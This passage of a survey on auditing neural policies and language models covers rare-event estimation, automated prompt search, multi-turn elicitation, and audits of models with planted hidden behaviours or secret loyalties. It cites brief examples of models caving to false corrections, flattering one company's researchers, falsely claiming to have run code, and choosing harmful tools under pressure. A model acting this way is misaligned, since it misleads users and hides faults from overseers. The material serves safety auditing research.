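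Activation extrapolation avoids this problem but depends on assumptions about how the internal numbers vary together. The braking score has two natural parts, 2v − d and 8 max(0, d − 90). Adding the first part from (50, 20) to the second part from (98, 20) gives −10 + 64 = 54, a decision to brake. No real state produces this combination, because an obstacle can't be 50 and 98 metres away at once. Treating the two parts as independent would therefore make the fault seem more common than it is. Extrapolation can also miss the fault completely if the recorded inputs all lie below 90 metres, because the second part is then always zero and there is nothing to extrapolate from.

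### Multilevel splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and targets and adds a method called GA-AMLS. It uses multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the braking fault, the chance of a distance beyond 90 metres is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of needless braking at such a distance is 19 per cent. Both are easier to estimate than their product.

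GA-AMLS chooses its levels automatically:

1. Take 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs, and compute the target's margin over the best other token for each.
2. Set a threshold that about 40 per cent of them pass. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. The steps favour activations that are plausible for the input distribution.
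4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until the margin reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that passed.

A probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4 to the power 23 is just under that.

The search runs entirely on activations, so it doesn't need to find an input, but it may reach activations that no input produces. Its estimates also depend heavily on the shape of the distribution fitted to the activations. On 12 tokens chosen for the hexadecimal inputs, assuming a bell curve made 92 per cent of the estimates at least a thousand times too low. The default distribution, which allows more extreme values, reduced this to 8 per cent. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

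### Choosing an estimator by the cost of an error

An estimate that is too low can lead a company to release a dangerous system, while one that is too high may waste auditors' time or delay a safe product. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Parulekar and Liu built a family of losses in which the user chooses how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. The losses stay finite even when an estimate is zero. The table gives average losses under two settings. The first penalises estimates that are too high and too low by the same factor about equally, and the second penalises underestimates much more.

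| Setting | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal cost | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal cost | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

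GA-AMLS does best when underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, though only barely on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD does best on all three models because it tends to guess too high. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD, while an engineer deciding which of many faults to repair first might prefer GA-AMLS. Relying on QLD's bias is a crude way to be cautious, however, since nobody knows how large the bias will be on a new model. Multiplying an estimate by a stated safety factor is more transparent, but it doesn't help when the estimate is zero.

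Importance sampling ranked first in the earlier study and last in this one, largely because the two studies treated estimates of zero differently. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu left the estimates unadjusted, which is closer to real use, where the true probabilities are unknown.

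The estimates used as true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a relative error of 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model with the same amount of computation. Both studies use small models, random strings and single tokens, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a large policy with realistic observations.

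### Rare actions on ordinary inputs

A policy that samples its actions can also take a rare action on a common input. For a single decision, the chance of this is easy to measure because the network outputs the probability of every action. If an action has a probability of one in a million on every input, a tester can read that number from the output without waiting for the action to occur.

The frequency of an event is harder to estimate when it depends on a long sequence of decisions. GPT-2, an early language model, chooses each token from 50,257 options, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. No one can add up the probabilities of all the outputs that count as the event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general procedure that separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they look like.

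*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling for a fixed prompt. The method changes a copy of the model's weights until the copy produces the event often, then samples from the copy and reweights its outputs. On a set of simple events with probabilities below one in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

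## Searching the text inputs of language-model agents

A language model that chats or operates software is also a policy. Its observation is the conversation so far: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the output of any tools it has used. Its action is the next reply or tool call, which it produces one token at a time. Wu and Hilton targeted single tokens, but an auditor usually cares about whole replies and may want to know, for example, what kinds of conversation lead a model to claim that it ran code when it didn't.

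Tool calls are the easiest actions to check. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), the model makes one call per turn, and a simulator's fixed rules determine whether it takes effect. But the model sometimes attempted the harmful call early in a run and later refused, so the auditor has to decide whether an attempt counts as taking the harmful action.

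For other replies, the target is usually a written description, and a second model judges whether the reply fits it. A search will exploit any gap in that description. In *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of odd model behaviour, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report that their first judge counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as self-harm advice. They had people label what the search found and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the labels.

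### Replacing one token at a time

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10³⁰¹ different prompts of 64 tokens. That is far fewer than the number of possible Atari screens, but the search can't move through prompts in small steps, because a token can only be replaced by another token, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and those numbers have a gradient, but a small step along it usually gives a list that matches no token.

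Some methods therefore use the gradient only to estimate which replacements would help, then run the model on the most promising ones and keep the best. They need the second step because a replacement can change the input too much for the gradient's estimate to be accurate. Suppose the braking policy's sensor can report only 60, 80 or 100 metres, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. At 80 metres the score is −40 and falls by 1 per metre, so the gradient predicts −20 at 60 metres and −60 at 100. The true score at 100 metres is 20. A search that relied on the gradient alone would move to 60 metres and miss the needless braking at 100 metres.

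In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) search for the prompt and the reply together. This suits an auditor who cares about the kind of reply but not its exact wording. Their findings include French inputs that a model continued in English.

Token replacement often produces gibberish, as Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. These unreadable prompts are the text counterpart of fooling images. The model does respond to them as the search found, but no ordinary user would type them.

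### Training a model to write the prompts

Li and colleagues instead train a second language model, the investigator, to write a prompt for any target it receives. When the target is an exact reply, the training has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on many ordinary prompts and record its replies.
2. Train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the prompt from the reply.
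3. Have it propose several prompts for each target reply, and train it to prefer those that make the reply more probable.
4. Repeat step 3 with a penalty on the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds produced.

Let p be the probabilities of the model under study and q those of the investigator. For a target reply y, the investigator should write prompts x that maximise the average of

log p(y | x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x | y).

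The first term rewards prompts that produce the reply, the second rewards fluent text and the third rewards variety. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator samples prompts in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x). This is the formula from the previous section, with the language model's distribution over text as the input distribution.

Variety needs its own term because the investigator can easily get almost any sentence by asking the model to repeat it. After one round of step 3, the investigator mostly did this. On a test with ordinary web text, its entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining four rounds raised the entropy to 1.43.

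When the target is a description, the investigator first writes a reply that fits it, then looks for a prompt that produces that reply. Li and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1 8B with 3,600 false answers to common questions and 3,804 behaviours from a manual of mental disorders. The table gives the percentage of targets for which the best of 25 prompts succeeded.

| Investigator's training | False answers | Disordered behaviour |
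|---|---|---|
| Predicting prompts from replies only | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| One round of preference training | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| All rounds combined | 85.2 | 80.7 |

Most of the success came from learning to predict prompts from replies, and the later rounds added at most about five percentage points. Allowing 25 attempts also raised the success rate. If the attempts succeeded independently, each would need only about a 7 per cent chance for at least one to succeed 85 per cent of the time. The small model under study also served as the judge, so its misconceptions could have affected the count.

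Rare behaviours are harder to search for. If a model shows a behaviour in one reply out of 10,000, nearly every prompt the investigator tries gets no reward, and it can't learn which prompts came close. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work at the research lab Transluce, describes a remedy called the propensity bound. This method samples replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower limit on how likely the model under study is to show the behaviour. The limit changes more smoothly from prompt to prompt, so the investigator can learn which prompts come closer.

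### Searching over several turns

Some behaviour appears only after several exchanges. The input to the second turn includes the model's reply to the first, which the search can't set freely. The search therefore has to run the conversation to get each reply, just as a search through a simulator has to run the episode.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of producing conversations that elicit a chosen behavior from a model. The first uses only prior knowledge, such as a fixed list of tests. The second trains a test writer on recorded conversations with the model under study. In the third, called online search, the test writer sends messages to the model and learns by trial and error from its responses.

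In one task, the test writer had to make the model abandon a correct answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open men's singles and kept to this answer after a first objection. When the test writer insisted that the official website listed Alexander Zverev as the winner, the model apologised and agreed. In another task, the test writer had to make the model ignore a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five models.

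| Source of the conversations | Abandons a correct answer | Ignores a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed tests | 4 | 25 |
| Untrained test writer | 2 | 8 |
| Writer trained on recorded conversations | 10 | 0 |
| Online search, one turn | 42 | 15 |
| Online search, two turns | 39 | 19 |

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45 and 19 per cent on these two tasks, and 77 per cent on a third task that involved harmful text. These figures use whichever version of online search did better on each model. Online search took a few thousand queries per task. The second approach used 140,000 recorded conversations, though one set of recordings can be used for many tasks.

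Online search was clearly better at making models abandon a correct answer. The fixed tests were better on average at making models ignore preferences, because three of the models still failed 35 to 40 per cent of those tests. But on the two largest models, the fixed tests succeeded in only 5 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 and 16 per cent for two-turn search.

Online search, like some fuzzers, often finds the same fault repeatedly. It tended to settle on one pattern, such as a user who flatly says the last answer is wrong, and use it in every conversation. Huang and colleagues got different patterns by training several test writers, each on a single example, but some of those patterns rarely worked on other examples.

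### Auditing models with a known hidden behaviour

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, it is unclear whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the audit missed it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 known hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

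The auditor was an agent built on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It didn't know which behaviour to look for, so its task was harder than inversion, which starts from a stated target. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's reply. Each tool also has a version in which a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results.

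| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion with helper | 58.0 |
| User sampling with helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The helper mattered largely because the agent used the tools poorly on its own. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it. Honesty steering, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

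User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, can reveal the triggering input directly. Models that flatter Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it without user sampling.

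Success rates differed widely between groups of models. Text completion with the helper succeeded on 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs for the two groups trained on documents. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so the overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies a rate of about 31 per cent for the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

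Running many agents can help. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier Anthropic study, tested agents on one model with a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that such results can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to natural behaviours. The scoring can also be too strict, since an agent got no credit for reporting a fault that the original Llama model already had.

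### Disposition or instruction

A language model does much of what its users ask, so the prompts that produce a given reply usually include some that simply request it. Finding one of these shows that the model can follow the request, but not that it tends to behave that way unasked.

This distinction is often unclear. One of the false answers Li and colleagues targeted was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the model replied in the same style, explaining how the transformation works. Li and colleagues present this as a hallucination, but the model may just have been continuing the story.

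One remedy is to exclude queries that directly ask for the bad behaviour. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, do this with a filter that gives such queries the lowest reward. They also search for categories of query, described in words, and score each category by the average response to many queries from it. Like the polytopes in a certified preimage, a category describes a set of inputs, but it comes with no guarantee about the outputs they produce. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B predicted that AI would come to rule humanity when people asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. Real users might well send such a query, and it doesn't ask for that prediction.

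Another remedy is to give the same prompts to a model that lacks the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in particular circumstances. Fixed tests detected nothing until the auditor knew which politician. When automated auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, they saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of audits of the smallest trained model, but in 70 per cent of audits of the same model without the training, so the auditors' prompts were evidently enough to produce the behaviour. Changing the politician's name worked better as a control. In fixed tests of a larger model, the right name produced the behaviour 18 per cent of the time, while four other names produced it 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

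An auditor can also remove the suspected instruction. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* tests each scenario with and without a note about the harmful action. Without the note, the model has to infer the action from the same facts. Both versions offer a harmless alternative. If the model acts harmfully only when the note is present, the note is the more likely explanation.

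Pressure on a model is harder to classify than a request. In PropensityBench, a test from Scale AI, models chose a dangerous tool 18.6 per cent of the time without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it. Because the models could still choose otherwise under pressure, both figures describe their dispositions under the stated conditions.

A single reply is weak evidence of how a model usually responds to a prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues collected over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and estimated how often each occurs by sampling many replies to the same prompts. Some patterns occurred consistently and others in only 1 per cent of replies. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The prompt didn't ask for Russian, and the researchers don't know why the model used it.

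Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a model has a tendency without finding a prompt that triggers it. They train the model briefly on examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn more under this restriction than one that doesn't. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The WeirdChat search had found prompts that led this model to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When 5 per cent of the trainable weights could change, the model learned to make the false claims 64 per cent as fully as when all of them could. It did not learn the other two behaviours.

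The method needs examples of the behaviour, so the auditor must already suspect it. Training too many or too few weights removes the difference, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the test gives a wrong answer. A positive result doesn't show which conversations trigger the behaviour, so the auditor must still search for them.

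## Checking a found input and repairing the policy

An input that a search returns may expose a fault, but the policy may also be handling it correctly, or the input may be impossible or meaningless. A tester can find out with six checks:

1. Run the policy again on the input exactly as it would receive it.
2. Find out whether the state is reachable.
3. Have a person or a trusted rule judge which action is right.
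4. Vary the input to see what the policy responds to.
5. Try the input on policies trained from other random seeds.
6. Group answers that show the same thing.

### Whether the input works and can occur

A search calculates inputs to many decimal places, but sensors and image files store rounded values. Suppose the braking policy's sensors report whole metres and whole metres per second. At (94.4, 29.8) the score is 0.4 and the policy brakes, but after rounding to (94, 30) the score is −2 and the policy does not brake. Beyond 90 metres, rounding changes the score by at most 7 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the policy still brakes after rounding for any input there with a score above 4.5.

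Images go through more steps before they reach the policy. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator that draws colour frames of 128 by 128 pixels, which their program crops to 84 by 84 and converts to grey for the agent. A tester should save the final frame in the environment's format, load it again and run the policy on that copy.

One recorded run from a permitted start to a state proves that the state is reachable. For example, if the car ahead starts 70 metres away and drives at 27 metres per second, the braking policy's car, travelling at 20, observes (98, 20) four seconds later. Failing to find such a run does not prove that a state is unreachable. The tester can call it unreachable only if a rule excludes it, as the rules of Seaquest exclude a second player submarine, or if it lies outside an over-approximation of the reachable states. Whether the policy can receive an input also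 depends on the sensor. If the sensor reported every distance beyond 90 metres as 90, the policy would never receive an input from the faulty triangle.

### Whether the action is wrong

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "oracle" for whatever supplies the right answer, such as a person or a known rule. The braking policy's oracle is a simple rule, "brake if d is below 2v", but most policies have no oracle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) notes that reinforcement learning has no correct labels for actions, so the only objective measure is the reward the agent ends up with. If the simulator can start from the found state, a tester can try each possible action there, continue the simulation, and compare the results.

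If people judge the action, they should see the observation but not the policy's choice, which might sway them. They also need to be able to answer that several actions are acceptable, or that they can't tell what the input shows.

Testing an agent in a new environment can settle a doubtful case. For example, it was unclear why the low-value driving scenes described earlier never showed a pedestrian about to be hit. The agent had trained among pedestrians who crossed carefully. When Rupprecht and colleagues put it among pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, it ran them over.

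### What the policy responds to

At 20 metres per second, the braking policy brakes for obstacles up to 40 metres away, does not brake for those between 40 and 97.1 metres, and brakes again for those farther away. This pattern reveals the fault much more clearly than the single input (98, 20). With images, a tester can erase or move one object at a time, as Booth and colleagues did with the red cylinder.

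Random noise is a useful control. Korkmaz counts a direction of change as highly sensitive only if a small step along it greatly reduces the agent's reward while a random step of the same size doesn't. If adding slight random noise to a found image stops the policy from taking the target action, the action probably depends on exact pixel values and not on the objects shown.

The fifth check is to retrain the policy on the same data from different random starting weights. The braking policy's training data contained no distances above 90 metres, so the data did not determine the weight of 8 on its last term. Another seed might have produced a weight of 5. That policy doesn't brake at (98, 20), where its score is −18, but it brakes needlessly at (100, 30), where its score is 10. A tester should repeat the search on each new policy as well as trying the inputs found earlier. A fault that appears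 with most seeds probably comes from the data or the training method, but one that appears with only one seed is still a fault if that seed produced the policy in use.

When a search returns hundreds of answers, grouping them before anyone judges them saves a great deal of work. To decide whether two answers belong together, a tester can run the policy at points along the straight line between them. The policy brakes all the way from (98, 20) to (100, 14), so those two belong in one group. It doesn't brake halfway between (98, 20) and (59, 30), so those two count as separate answers. This test can split a curved region into several groups. Points on the line between two images are blends that look like neither, so grouping images by the feature that the fourth check identified usually works better.

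### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Example | What a tester can report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | (59, 30) | This situation makes the policy act, and rightly so. |
| Reachable error | (98, 20), behind a car that is pulling away | The policy has a fault, and the recorded run reproduces it. |
| Unreachable error | (98, 20), if the sensor never reports more than 90 metres | The policy would act wrongly if it ever received this input, for example after a change of sensor. |
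| Meaningless input | Static that makes a game-playing agent fire | The network produces this action here, but nobody can say whether it is right. |

If the tester has looked for a run that reaches the state and found none, the accurate report is "an error not known to be reachable". None of the verdicts measures how often the policy makes the error, which depends on the input distribution.

### Inputs that mean something only to the network

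Static may be meaningless to people and still contain patterns that the network learned from real data. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

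average of y f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest y f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.5, and an attacker can lower the agreement by 0.8 on every image. The average then falls to −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust.

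To test whether classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A person wouldn't notice the changes, so the new labels looked wrong. The researchers trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the right labels. The table gives the percentage classified correctly. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger ones.

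| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing because the visible objects in those training images were consistently paired with the wrong label. A classifier that had learned from those objects would have scored below the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The classifiers must have learned from the faint changes, and what they learned also worked on real photographs. In the middle row, a small part of the accuracy could have come from visible features that the alterations strengthened.

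Other researchers dispute how to interpret this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features.

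An input that looks meaningless to people may therefore still contain a pattern that predicts the right action in training, and the network may be responding to that pattern. A tester could investigate with a version of the same experiment. They would collect found inputs for every action, train a new network to predict the action from them, and run it on ordinary frames. If the new network agrees with the original policy more often than chance, the found inputs contain patterns that also occur in ordinary play.

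Ilyas and colleagues warn that forcing explanations to look natural hides features that the network uses. Searching with a generator that draws only clean frames makes the results readable, but it can miss the faint patterns that drive some of the policy's decisions.

### Networks whose inversions people can read

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered by the small changes that most increase its error, which penalises reliance on non-robust features. It also makes classifiers easier to invert. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They changed a starting image until the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer nearly matched those for a different target image. The result often still looked like the starting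 image when they used the ordinary network, but it resembled the target when they used the adversarially trained one, even if the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the network's training data.

They then limited how much the image could change. The ordinary network's numbers came close to the target's after a small change. The adversarially trained network's numbers came close only after a change much larger than any used in its training, so the training had made it harder to fool even well outside that range.

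Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, inverted such a network for whole classes, which is closer to inverting a policy for an action. They used gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class and obtained recognisable pictures without a generator. Their pictures had an Inception Score, which is higher for images that another classifier labels confidently, of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But on a measure of distance from real photographs, they were much further away, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their Inception Score was high because the images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other classifiers too. Starting from random blurs with the typical colours and layout of the class also helped.

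The network that produced these pictures classified only 45 per cent of photographs correctly, so a clear picture isn't evidence that the network decides well. Readable inversions can still expose a shortcut. If a classifier relies on the background instead of the animal, the search repaints the background. Santurkar and colleagues saw this with some of their classifiers for horses and zebras.

An auditor can't simply retrain a policy adversarially to make it readable, because the inversions would then describe the retrained policy and not the one in use.

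### What a network ignores

A network can also fail by not responding to a change that matters. At 20 metres per second, the braking policy gives the same score of 6 to an obstacle 34 metres away and one 98 metres away, though it should brake only for the nearer one. This is an invariance-based adversarial example, which Jacobsen and colleagues define as an input for which the right answer changes while the network's output, or the activity in one of its layers, stays the same.

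Researchers built an image classifier that can run exactly backwards. Its final layer holds the class scores and a much longer list of numbers that don't affect its decision. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent of VGG19, an ordinary network. A gradient search on an ordinary 152-layer network gave similar results, so the invertible design was not the cause.

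They attribute this to standard training, which rewards a classifier for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence. In one test, they added to each handwritten training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the label. An ordinary network made no errors in training, then misclassified 73.8 per cent of test digits that lacked the pixel. When a background texture revealed the label instead, and the textures were shuffled in the test, the error rate was 87.8 per cent. A policy could similarly learn to rely on a marker in its simulator.

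Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measured how much networks and people differ in what they ignore. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural input. For each of ten standard vision networks, they made metamers by adjusting white noise until the activity in the chosen layer matched, which also made all later layers match. They then asked groups of about 20 people to sort the images into 16 categories.

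Images that matched an early layer were easy to recognise. When images matched one of the last layers, people did little better than the 6 per cent expected from guessing, although the networks classified these images like the originals. Two speech networks gave a similar result when people had to choose among 793 words. Adversarial training made the images considerably easier to recognise, whereas training with random noise of the same size did not. Penalising rough textures during the search helped less than adversarial training. For every network, people still recognised the images less reliably than the network did.

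Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer images from a standard ResNet-50. Across networks, the images that people recognised were mostly ones that other networks also recognised, so much of what a network ignores seems specific to that network. This is consistent with the evidence that networks share non-robust features, since two networks can respond to the same faint patterns but ignore different things.

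*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) uses this by matching several networks at once, which can produce natural-looking images even for late layers. A tester could try the same with policies by searching for one input that triggers the action in policies trained from several seeds. The inputs found this way should be easier to interpret, but the search would miss faults that only one policy has. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the metamer method to networks that work on graphs instead of images or sounds.

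### Evidence from policies

The evidence on policies is sparser and less direct. Korkmaz computed the direction in which the smallest change to one Atari screen would alter the agent's decision, then added a small step in that direction to every screen of another game. Random steps of the same size had little effect. The computed directions were strongly related across screens and, in several cases, across different Atari games. Adversarially trained agents shared sensitive directions with ordinary agents.

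Korkmaz takes this as evidence that Atari environments contain non-robust features. But a pattern that pushes an agent towards the same action on every screen would lower its score even if the pattern predicted nothing about the game. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this possibility for classifiers by training new networks on the patterns alone.

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared what two maze-navigating agents treat as equivalent. Their networks were identical up to the output layer, but one was trained with DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze. The DQN network represented two places similarly if they occupied matching positions in the maze's symmetrical layout, while the PPO network did so if they required the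 same move. Another value-learning method, which collects its data as PPO does, produced the DQN pattern, so the difference seems to come from what each method learns to predict. The broad pattern also appeared in pole balancing and Pong.

This suggests retraining with a different algorithm as well as a different seed in the fifth check, because a fault may come from what the algorithm leads the network to ignore. It also suggests that searches matching a PPO agent's hidden layers may return a mixture of different situations that share an action. Halvagal and colleagues measured similarity between real states and did not generate inputs, so the point about searches has yet to be tested.

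### Adding found states to the training data

The simplest repair is to label a found state with the correct action, add it to the training data and continue training. With reinforcement learning, one can instead start some training episodes in the found state, so that the agent learns from the reward.

Retraining on a single state can leave most of the fault in place. Suppose the tester adds (98, 20) with the label "do not brake", and retraining changes only the last term's weight, which starts at 8. Any weight up to 7.25 corrects this state, so training might stop at 7. The faulty region then shrinks in area from 57.1 to 37.5, and the policy still brakes needlessly at (100, 20). A tester who reran only the original input would miss the remaining fault.

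Retraining can also correct the policy's action at the found state while making its behaviour worse elsewhere. Lowering the weight on speed from 2 to 1.7 brings the score at (98, 20) down to zero, so the policy no longer brakes there. But at 20 metres per second it now brakes only within 34 metres instead of 40, and late braking is much worse than a needless stop. To prevent this, retraining should include the original training data, and the tester should repeat the ordinary tests afterwards.

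Adding more states from the same region constrains the repair better. If the added states include (99, 28), the last term's weight must fall to 4.78 and the faulty area shrinks to 4.0. Removing the faulty area completely requires a weight of 4 or less, and only the corner at (100, 30) imposes that limit.

### Training on whole regions

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* compares training on single points with training on regions. In this paper, a certificate is a network that marks states as safe under a fixed controller. Every marked state must satisfy the safety limits, and the controller must lead from it to another marked state. A marked state that breaks either condition is a counterexample, and training on counterexamples repairs the certificate.

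The older method finds counterexamples one at a time with gradient attacks. The new one covers most of the counterexamples with boxes, samples many states from them, and checks each one exactly before training on it. When either method stops finding counterexamples, a formal verifier examines the whole domain, and any counterexample it finds goes back into training. The table shows the percentage of truly safe states that the final certificate covers and the total time taken, both averaged over three random starts.

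| Task | Covered, attacks | Covered, regions | Minutes, attacks | Minutes, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9 | 97.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Unicycle | 94.3 | 94.6 | 97 | 21 |
| Racing car | none | 61.6 | over 150 | 29 |
| Cart pole | 45.9 | 45.0 | 139 | 33 |
| Robot arm | 49.0 | 69.9 | 133 | 29 |

The new method improves coverage most clearly on the robot arm and the racing car, for which the attacks produced no certificate within the time limit. On the other tasks, the differences in coverage are small compared with the variation between runs. The boxes fit the cart pole's curved boundaries poorly, which may explain why they brought no gain there. The times for attacks on the unicycle and the robot arm varied so much that three runs are too few to show how much time the new method saves.

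A further experiment replaced the boxes with states drawn at random from the whole domain. On the robot arm, training with random states produced no certificate in 5,000 rounds, while training with the boxes produced one in about 2,100, so knowing where the counterexamples lie matters on this harder task. On the pendulum, training with random states took only about a quarter more rounds than with the boxes.

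These results are for networks that evaluate states rather than choose actions, on tasks with only two to six state variables. The same approach should work for a policy with few inputs if a rule gives the right action for every state in a region. Nobody can yet enumerate the regions for a policy that takes images as input.

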